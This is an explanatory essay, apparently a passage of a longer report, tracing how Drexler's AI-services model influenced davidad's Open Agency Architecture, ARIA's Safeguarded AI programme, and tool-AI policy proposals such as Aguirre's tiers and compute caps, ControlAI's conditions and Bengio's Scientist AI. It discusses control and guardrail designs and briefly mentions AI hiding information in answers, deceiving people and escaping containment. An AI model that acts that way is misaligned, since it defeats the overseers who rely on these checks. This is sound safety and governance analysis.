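In his proposal, davidad borrowed from Drexler's model, although his own post came out first. Both were at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Drexler had worked out his model before he published it. Kolly and Segerie write that the proposal's name came from Drexler's model, "along with many high-level ideas". Their explanation grew out of discussions with davidad, so this is close to an acknowledgement from him. In his post, davidad credits Drexler with persuading him that designers can make secret cooperation among AI systems very unlikely, though he thinks this takes careful design and a large number of systems. He also calls several components "AI services".

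The mathematics came from other people, and davidad named the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's work on uncertainty and Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant's work on describing the boundaries between a person or group and the rest of the world. He also saw much similarity to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposals for provably beneficial AI. Drexler's documented contribution is therefore the division of roles, and davidad acknowledged his open agency model, not specifically the 2019 report. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page describes the architecture as a proposal by davidad and Drexler "among others", which makes the two designs sound more alike than they are.

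They also differ in how they handle the most powerful AI. Nate Soares had told Drexler that if people divide AI into services, either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain the whole alignment problem. Davidad accepted that his planning step would contain a very powerful system, and relied on the limits and the proofs to control it. He conceded that if the central problem was to build an AI to which humanity could permanently hand over control, his design avoided that problem. He saw the design as a compromise for a world short of time.

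### From a forum post to a government programme

Davidad was the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with Stuart Russell, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, and others. The paper describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One of these is Safeguarded AI, the programme davidad led at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. In March 2024 he added a note to his 2022 post calling the post largely outdated, but he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

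ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Some teams would write the mathematical tools, others would train AI to use them, and a third group would try them on real problems. By August 2024, ARIA's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), also discussed working with other countries through joint workshops and shared funding.

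A call for software developers in early 2025 offered £14.2 million for an expected three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). That April, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on safety guarantees for particular uses. One team studied the supply of medicines by interviewing more than 80 people in the industry and building mathematical models of how deliveries work.

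The plan changed that November. Davidad had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected all the applicants, because AI companies were likely to develop most of the necessary skills anyway. When a colleague asked why they didn't stop, they did, and ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the mathematical tools.

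In April 2026, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* reported that davidad had handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three years. She had worked on it from the start, and he stayed on as an adviser. A month later, Ammann wrote in the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that countries were less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. The programme would instead help society withstand attacks and failures, starting with cybersecurity.

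ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let existing ones finish. Its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. They will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, including code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and a clear statement of what each proof assumes.

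This work has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, which produced verified software that withstood determined attacks, including on a helicopter with people aboard. However, the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly as systems became larger, a problem Ammann expects AI to help with.

The new plan also needs a much simpler world model. To prove that encryption software works, people have to describe the software and the computer it runs on, but not the economy or the weather. The programme is therefore more likely to produce something useful, but it is also less like the 2022 architecture, which was meant to keep a very powerful AI safe while it acted in the world.

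Most of the results so far are theoretical. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, davidad said a thesis of several hundred pages on the mathematics of world models would come out that September. Programmers had started building a database to let many AI systems build and check large proofs together. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

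That would match his original estimate of five to ten years, which many people had found absurdly short, but he thought it was too late for the original purpose. In everything he did from 2022 to 2025, he had assumed that countries would agree to use AI only by safe methods. He gave up that assumption after Reuters reported on a large Chinese project to make advanced chips without foreign equipment, because he thought the project gave China too much reason to keep racing. He now expects both rogue and well-behaved AI systems, and hopes the well-behaved ones will use the tools to prove things to one another and defend against the rogue ones.

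The revised aim resembles Drexler's 2019 proposal to use AI services to strengthen the world's defences before dangerous agents arrive. Ammann's thesis does not attribute the aim to Drexler, and none of the 17 works on its reading list is by him.

### Can anyone build the world model?

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, told davidad that world models had always seemed to him to move the uncertainty elsewhere. If he didn't know whether an AI was safe, he didn't see how he could be any surer that the model used to check it was right. The freezers with a shared battery illustrate the problem.

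Davidad answered that people would use his kind of model to settle questions such as whether anyone can prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. It would not have to predict the future in detail. He thought people could check the model's assumptions because successful scientific theories are usually fairly simple. Thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, would have to review them with help from AI. A design or a proof based on those theories might be too complicated for anyone to follow, but a trusted program could check each step.

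This answer works better for physics than for human behaviour. A few equations describe how a freezer warms up, but nobody has equations for how a town will react to a vaccine rumour. Kolly and Segerie could not tell how much of human civilisation the model would have to include. Davidad thought the model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Another reader doubted this and asked whether the model would need to include every undiscovered flaw in a computer's software.

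Kolly and Segerie also worried that AI companies might have to stop building larger models for a year or more when they were already close to AGI, and that somebody would have to decide which countries, religions or future generations took part in the bargaining and how much weight each received. One of the two later complained that nobody had produced even a toy version of the plan after two years. He still valued the plan and said it had helped inspire constructability, the proposal for AI made of readable code.

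Davidad would give a superintelligent system only problems with a single correct solution, adding tiebreaking rules until no choice remained, to stop it from hiding anything in its answer. He guessed that such problems account for just 5% to 12% of economic output. Planning a vaccine delivery route might be one, once people had decided who should be vaccinated first.

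## Did the report shape the policy case for tool AI?

Until 2025, davidad worked on the assumption that countries would agree to use powerful AI only by safe methods. From 2023, other people tried to bring about such an agreement by campaigning for laws that would stop companies from building AGI or superintelligence but let them keep building AI that people control. Many of the campaigners called this tool AI. It sounds a lot like Drexler's services, and one of the most detailed proposals cites his 2019 model. But Drexler expected services to prevail largely because they would be more practical than agents, whereas the campaigners expected agents to prevail unless the law restricted them.

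### Tool AI, not AGI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for tool AI at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 12 November 2024. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he promised an inspiring future with tool AI and called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". By AGI he meant a smarter-than-human system that can do virtually any task. The institute promoted his argument in *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, an issue of a newsletter with more than 43,000 subscribers, and posted the video of his talk that December as *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI*.

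People at the institute had known about Drexler's model for years, because the institute had organised the Puerto Rico workshop where he presented it in 2019. Tegmark's case didn't necessarily come from Drexler, though, since Karnofsky had drawn the contrast between tools and agents in 2012, before the report.

A clearer link appears in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre (2025), another physicist and a co-founder of the institute. The essay sets out which systems governments should forbid, license or mostly leave alone. Aguirre wrote it in a personal capacity but described it as compatible with the institute's position.

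### Aguirre's test

Aguirre reads AGI as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting without much human oversight, generality means handling many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and intelligence means competence at those tasks. He thinks AI is most dangerous when it is strong in all three. Humans have that combination, and a machine with it could replace them entirely.

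An appendix gives a threshold for each property:

- A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without significant supervision. It also counts if somebody could easily make it do so.
- It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, does things its developers did not deliberately train it for, and can learn new tasks.
- It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

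The number of strong properties determines a system's risk tier. Aguirre uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and GPT-4 as examples. The table applies his definitions to those two and to an imaginary agent that runs a business as well as an expert manager would:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
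| Chatbot (GPT-4) | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| Agent that runs a business | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 |

A company could train a tier 1 system without asking anyone, though it might need a safety case before release. Systems strong in two properties fall in tier 2, where the developer would have to register the training and let independent auditors test the result. In tier 3, the government would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training began. The developer would also have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and include an off switch that nobody could remove. Tier 4 covers any system that exceeds certain limits on computing power, and companies could not build one until countries agreed to raise the limits.

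The tiers leave room for judgement. Aguirre would put an expert system for virology in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive, because of what people might do with it. An agent that ran a shop but kept making mistakes would be weak in intelligence and belong in tier 2.

Chatbots are the hardest systems to classify. GPT-4 was weak in intelligence by this standard, but Aguirre counts OpenAI's later model o3 as strong, so a chatbot built on a model like o3 would move up to tier 2. If a programmer could easily connect it to other software and have it do long tasks on its own, it would be in tier 3 even if it was only being used to answer questions. So the classification depends on what a model could do with a little extra work, as well as on the product a company sells.

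Drexler's translator would probably count as intelligent and narrow by Aguirre's definitions, because its scope is fixed however much it knows. A comprehensive collection of services would be general and intelligent as a whole. Aguirre would accept such a collection as tool AI if people stayed in control of it, but it would move into tier 3 if it could run without them.

### Limits on computing power

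Aguirre would back up these rules with two caps on computation. Producing any AI output, including all the training behind it, could take no more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. He estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the first cap would allow about 50 times as much.

The cap on speed is meant to stop a system from thinking far faster than the people supervising it. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs at most about 10¹⁶ operations a second to keep up with a person reading or writing, and the cap would allow 10,000 times that. But o3 used so much computing on a set of abstract puzzles that matching a person's speed would have taken around 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the entire cap. The same limit could therefore permit many models like GPT-4 running at human speed, but only about one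 system computing as heavily as o3 did on the puzzles.

The counting rule has an unexpected effect on AI services. If several models contribute to an answer, Aguirre adds up the training of all of them. A thousand separately trained services the size of AlphaFold, which used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, would come to:

1,000 × 2 × 10²⁰ = 2 × 10²³ operations

That is far below the cap. Sixty separately trained models as large as GPT-4 would exceed it:

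60 × 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations

If one such model filled all sixty roles, its training would count only once. The rule therefore suits both the collection of small specialists that Drexler imagined in 2019 and his later idea of one model in many roles. It would discourage developers from training many large models separately, though separate training is one way to get critics that don't all miss the same errors.

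Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because very few companies make advanced chips. ASML alone builds the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and Nvidia and a few others design them. New chips could be designed to run only with regular permission from a regulator, or to connect only to approved chips. Regulators could also check roughly where a chip is. If it returns a signed message within ten milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

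In his example of how this might start, the American government asks companies to stop any training above the cap, then requires them to register large training runs. It also negotiates with China and other chip-making countries to set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

He admits the caps would weaken as programmers learned to get the same results with less computing. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, something that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁶ in about two and a half years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limits, and would eventually need rules based on what systems can do.

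### Who pays for the damage

Regulation takes years, so Aguirre wants legislators to begin with liability. If an agent running an online pharmacy sent the wrong medicine to thousands of patients, they would usually have to prove under American law that a particular company was at fault, which is difficult when nobody understands why the agent made the mistake. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems strong in all three properties, so the patients would only have to show that the system caused the harm.

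He would also make liability joint and several, so the patients could recover the full amount from any responsible company, such as the developer or the firm hosting the model. The companies would then have to divide the bill among themselves. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, criminal penalties. American law already applies strict liability to people who transport explosives or keep wild animals.

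A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, that it stayed below a computing threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps, or that it was provably safe and controllable. Ordinary liability rules would then apply. Aguirre hopes that companies would stop building autonomous general systems and invest in safer products instead, because they would bear the cost of any disaster.

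The exemption for low computing power looks like the weakest of these. It would cover even an autonomous, general and highly capable agent if somebody found a way to train it with little computing power. Given the trend toward more efficient training in image recognition, an agent that needs too much computing power for the exemption might qualify a few years later without being any safer.

### What Aguirre took from Drexler

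Aguirre allows tools to be powerful and even partly autonomous. He asks that people make the important decisions, and that anything a system does on its own come with a guarantee, meaning a stated chance of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He warns that tools can still be unsafe, and compares the difference between tools and AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

Aguirre also suggests combining AI systems and ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor. Some of the parts might be opaque, but none would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be both very general and very capable. In a footnote, he credits "several researchers" with developing the idea and gives Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and davidad's Open Agency Architecture as examples. This shows that Aguirre knew the model and used it to explain how narrow tools could do broad work, but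 not that the three-part test, the caps or the liability rules came from Drexler.

In the same footnote, Aguirre concedes that modular systems might take more engineering than one huge network, and says that limits on computing would help "by making the safer, more transparent path also the more practical one". Drexler had thought it fortunate that the safer path was already the practical one. Aguirre is closer to Shah's view that a large integrated system will often perform better, and he wants to change the law so that companies choose modular systems anyway.

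Drexler and Aguirre also differ on how to handle AGI agents. Drexler expected somebody to build them unless people prevented it, and hoped that strong defences could contain any that appeared. Aguirre is trying to stop anyone from building them until people know how to control them.

### A rule against the engine of AI services

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against superintelligence, proposed a stricter regime. In October, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) called for a worldwide cap on the computing used to train an AI system and an international consortium to oversee AGI. A year later, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, was promoting *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would then build international institutions that could withstand rivalry between them. In the last phase, scientists would learn to measure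 intelligence and design powerful AI that stays under human control.

The plan's four conditions are that AI systems must not improve other AI systems, break out of the environment that contains them, have abilities nobody can predict, or exceed human intelligence across general tasks. ControlAI proposed similar conditions to the American government in a March 2025 letter, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*. The letter described "tool" or "narrow" AI as systems without the abilities that make AI dangerous to develop and disloyal to its users. A new regulator would require separate licences to train models above 10²⁵ operations, run large data centres and build applications. Developers would have to declare the purpose of each application.

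Declaring a purpose for each application resembles Drexler's idea of giving every service a defined task. But neither the letter nor the executive summary of ControlAI's plan mentions Drexler, and the plan's first condition would forbid the process at the centre of his model, in which a service designs and trains new services, such as a translator, on request.

Miotti explained the reason in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview in October 2024. He argued that if AI can improve AI, it can soon get past any limit people have set. Drexler had also expected automated research to move very fast, but he thought people could supervise it when somebody turned the research into an application. ControlAI wants to intervene earlier because it doubts people could keep up by then.

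Drexler and Miotti also mean different things by "bounded". Drexler calls a service bounded if its job, resources and running time are limited. Miotti calls a system bounded if its developers can say before releasing it what it will and won't be able to do. AlphaFold qualifies because it produces protein structures and nothing else. A language model that translates one page and then stops is bounded in Drexler's sense, but it fails Miotti's test if nobody knows what else it can do. Miotti thought developers could bound some general systems too, for example by showing that a model had never seen chemistry data and had not learned chemistry some other way.

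### An AI that explains but doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system designed not to be an agent. It is meant to explain the world rather than act in it or please people. One part generates theories that could explain a set of observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for their own uncertainty.

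Bengio and his colleagues want to use it to speed up research, including research on AI safety, and as a guardrail for agents that companies build regardless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants to change the settings of a chemical plant, and that people will accept at most a 0.1% chance of a serious accident. Scientist AI considers two theories of how the plant behaves. One has a 70% chance of being right and implies an accident risk of 0.01%. The other has a 30% chance and implies a risk of 1%. The overall risk is:

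0.7 × 0.01% + 0.3 × 1% ≈ 0.31%

That is too high, so the guardrail blocks the change. A system that considered only the likelier theory would have allowed it.

Scientist AI is closer to Karnofsky's tools than to Drexler's services, many of which act in the world. Developers would score it on how well it explains what has happened, which addresses Yudkowsky's old objection that a program scored by the results of its advice might learn to mislead people. They would still have to keep it from learning to steer events the way the imaginary climate forecaster did in the comments on Scott Alexander's review.

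As a guardrail, the system has much the same job as a critic in one of Drexler's open agencies. The paper's abstract doesn't mention Drexler, however. The main reasons it gives for the proposal are that AI companies were concentrating on general agents and that experiments had shown agents deceiving people. It includes a call for researchers, developers and policymakers to favour the safer path, but not for a law against the other one.

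The Foresight Institute has a closer personal connection to Drexler, who helped found it in 1986. Its "Tool AI Pathway", one of two scenarios for the years up to 2035, describes a world of powerful, controllable systems with limited agency. Christine Peterson, another of the institute's founders, and Aguirre both contributed to the project. *Two new AI futures mapped out* calls the scenarios starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements", so the pathway is not a policy proposal. The institute arranged for Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about the pathway's milestones. If people keep answering them, the scenario will be easier to check than Drexler's report has been.

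### Why not let the market decide?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that none of this law is necessary. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. This view is closer to Drexler's original optimism than anything the campaigners wrote, although Drexler expected AI to become much more powerful than the word "normal" suggests.

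The campaigners are less hopeful about what companies will do if left alone. Aguirre writes that the companies racing towards AGI hope to capture a large part of the world's economic output, about $100 trillion a year, by replacing workers. A tool that makes an accountant twice as productive still leaves the accountant's salary to pay, while an agent that does the whole job removes that expense. Gwern Branwen had made a related argument years earlier about how people slow machines down.

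Countries have a similar incentive if they believe AGI would bring military power. Aguirre answers that they wouldn't keep control of AGI. He describes the contest between America and China as a race to decide which country superintelligence takes over first, and thinks each government could come to see that winning would leave it worse off. He wants America to spend its money on secure chips, verified software and scientific research instead. His argument depends on governments believing that nobody could control AGI. A government that expected to control it, or that thought its rival would build it anyway, would still have a reason to race.

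When the podcast's host suggested that companies had their own reasons to keep AI from escaping, Miotti replied that everyone already has a reason to avoid extinction, yet the companies were taking the risk anyway. He supported liability but also wanted compulsory rules, because he thought competition and accidents would defeat even well-meaning companies.

### When a tool becomes an agent

Laws that treat tools leniently would achieve little if anyone could quickly turn a tool into an agent. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He had estimated a 90% chance that combining existing techniques would be enough to reach human-level agency, noting that "wrappers", or extra software around a language model, can already make it act as an agent.

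He suggests training systems to plan poorly, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. His legal rules also address the problem. A system counts as passive only if its ability to act would remain very limited after modest changes, and regulators would have to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. These precautions make the exemption for passive systems safer, but they also mean that few of the most capable general models would qualify. To avoid strict liability, a company would have to make its model narrower or weaker, or prove that it was controllable.

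The problem affects Drexler's model too, because a foundation model can do a series of bounded jobs and then work as an agent as soon as someone gives it an open-ended goal and the means to act. In 2019, Drexler could expect that assembling an agent's components would take extra effort, but many of them already existed when Aguirre was writing.

### Drawing the line

ControlAI's proposed ban on AI improving AI shows how hard it is to write these ideas into law. The plan allows AI to correct typing errors or write trivial functions for an AI researcher, but not to play "a major role" in the research. In *Critique of The Narrow Path*, starship006 (2024) asked when minor help becomes a major role. Many programmers let an AI write the first version of a function and then edit it, though they could have written it themselves more slowly. It is unclear how much time the AI has to save before its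 role becomes major. The author expected laboratories to fiercely resist any rule that slowed their basic work, and preferred a less burdensome plan that focused on testing whether people could keep AI under control.

Someone from the ControlAI side answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning programs produced by a mathematical search rather than written by a person, so ordinary software would be unaffected. The critic pointed out that ChatGPT is a found system, as is nearly every other useful AI. The definition is therefore clear, but it does little to reduce the rule's burden on the companies it targets.

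In the podcast, Miotti said that Nvidia would be allowed to use AI to design chips, and OpenAI's staff would be allowed to use it to transcribe a meeting, but they would not be allowed to use GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5. He left the cases in between to the courts, as with other laws. He also acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their current systems to speed up work on the next ones.

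Aguirre's test depends on measuring autonomy, but *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) reports that people still lack tools to measure or control how agentlike a system is. Aguirre deals with this partly by using different rules for different purposes. An outright ban needs a clear line, so he bases it on computing power, which people can count. For autonomy, which is vaguer, developers would have to persuade an auditor that their system deserved an exemption. This is sensible, though auditors would still need a way to judge the developers' arguments.

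Another commenter thought the ControlAI plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does not stop people from finding better algorithms. Aguirre's worry about falling computing costs is the same problem.

### Regulation and surveillance

In *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma*, from November 2023, Roman Leventov wrote that Drexler's open agency model might make AI regulation more acceptable to its opponents. He said the model answers their main objections, which were that regulation would concentrate power and restrict people's political and ethical views.

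Because people choose the goals in Drexler's design, a regulator could in principle check that the planning and criticising systems were sound without deciding what anyone used them for. A church and a trade union could use the same approved planner for opposite purposes. A single agent's goals and knowledge are mixed in one network, so it would be much harder for a regulator to approve the system without also approving its values.

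Leventov wrote that this would still require "a lot of nasty compute surveillance" to stop people from developing or running AI that didn't follow the model. New chips, for example, might have to check that an AI system was approved before running it. He expected this to annoy some opponents of regulation, but like Charlie Steiner, he cited Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and saw no other way to keep the risk acceptable.

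Aguirre hopes for a milder system, in which only a few large companies would face requirements and regulators would see how much computing their chips did but not their data or models. Miotti argues that acting early would protect privacy, because governments would need much more intrusive surveillance once dangerous AI had spread to ordinary computers. Both replies depend on dangerous systems needing a lot of specialised hardware, which Aguirre expects to become less true.

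Leventov's post is named after Drexler's open agency model, which is clear evidence that Drexler influenced an argument about regulation. But that model dates from 2023 and is not the one in the Comprehensive AI Services report, and nothing in the post suggests that lawmakers took it up.

### What anyone had adopted by late 2026

The campaigners have persuaded many people but have not yet got the laws they want. ControlAI reports in *The Direct Institutional Plan* that it has won support from senior politicians and drafted bills for Britain and America. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

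Daniel Kokotajlo had read Drexler's report in 2019 and still thought agents more likely than tools. He and five others wrote a July 2026 plan to slow the arrival of superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they wanted to spread its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, said the world was still on track for a "really scary status quo".

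Some existing law deals with similar risks. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the government later withdrew it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Aguirre complains that the Act exempts military AI and does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. The British government has funded research through davidad's Safeguarded AI programme, which imposes no restrictions.

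Among companies, Microsoft has come closest to the campaigners' language. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, set up a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, an article from Digital Watch, says this superintelligence should be controllable, bounded and subordinate to people. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) also has the company check whether its most advanced models can do expert work autonomously and whether they can undermine human control.

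This expert work includes AI research, which ControlAI would mostly forbid AI systems to do. The framework describes a loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model in use.

Microsoft's emphasis on human control resembles Drexler's, but that is no evidence that the company drew on his work or on the tool-AI campaign. Microsoft wants very powerful systems that stay subordinate to people, whereas Drexler relied on separate systems with limited jobs, and Aguirre on keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart. Under Aguirre's rules, an agent strong in all three properties would be in tier 3 however well it behaved, and Microsoft would need an approved safety case before releasing it. Microsoft also still intends to build superintelligence, which Aguirre and ControlAI want governments to ban.
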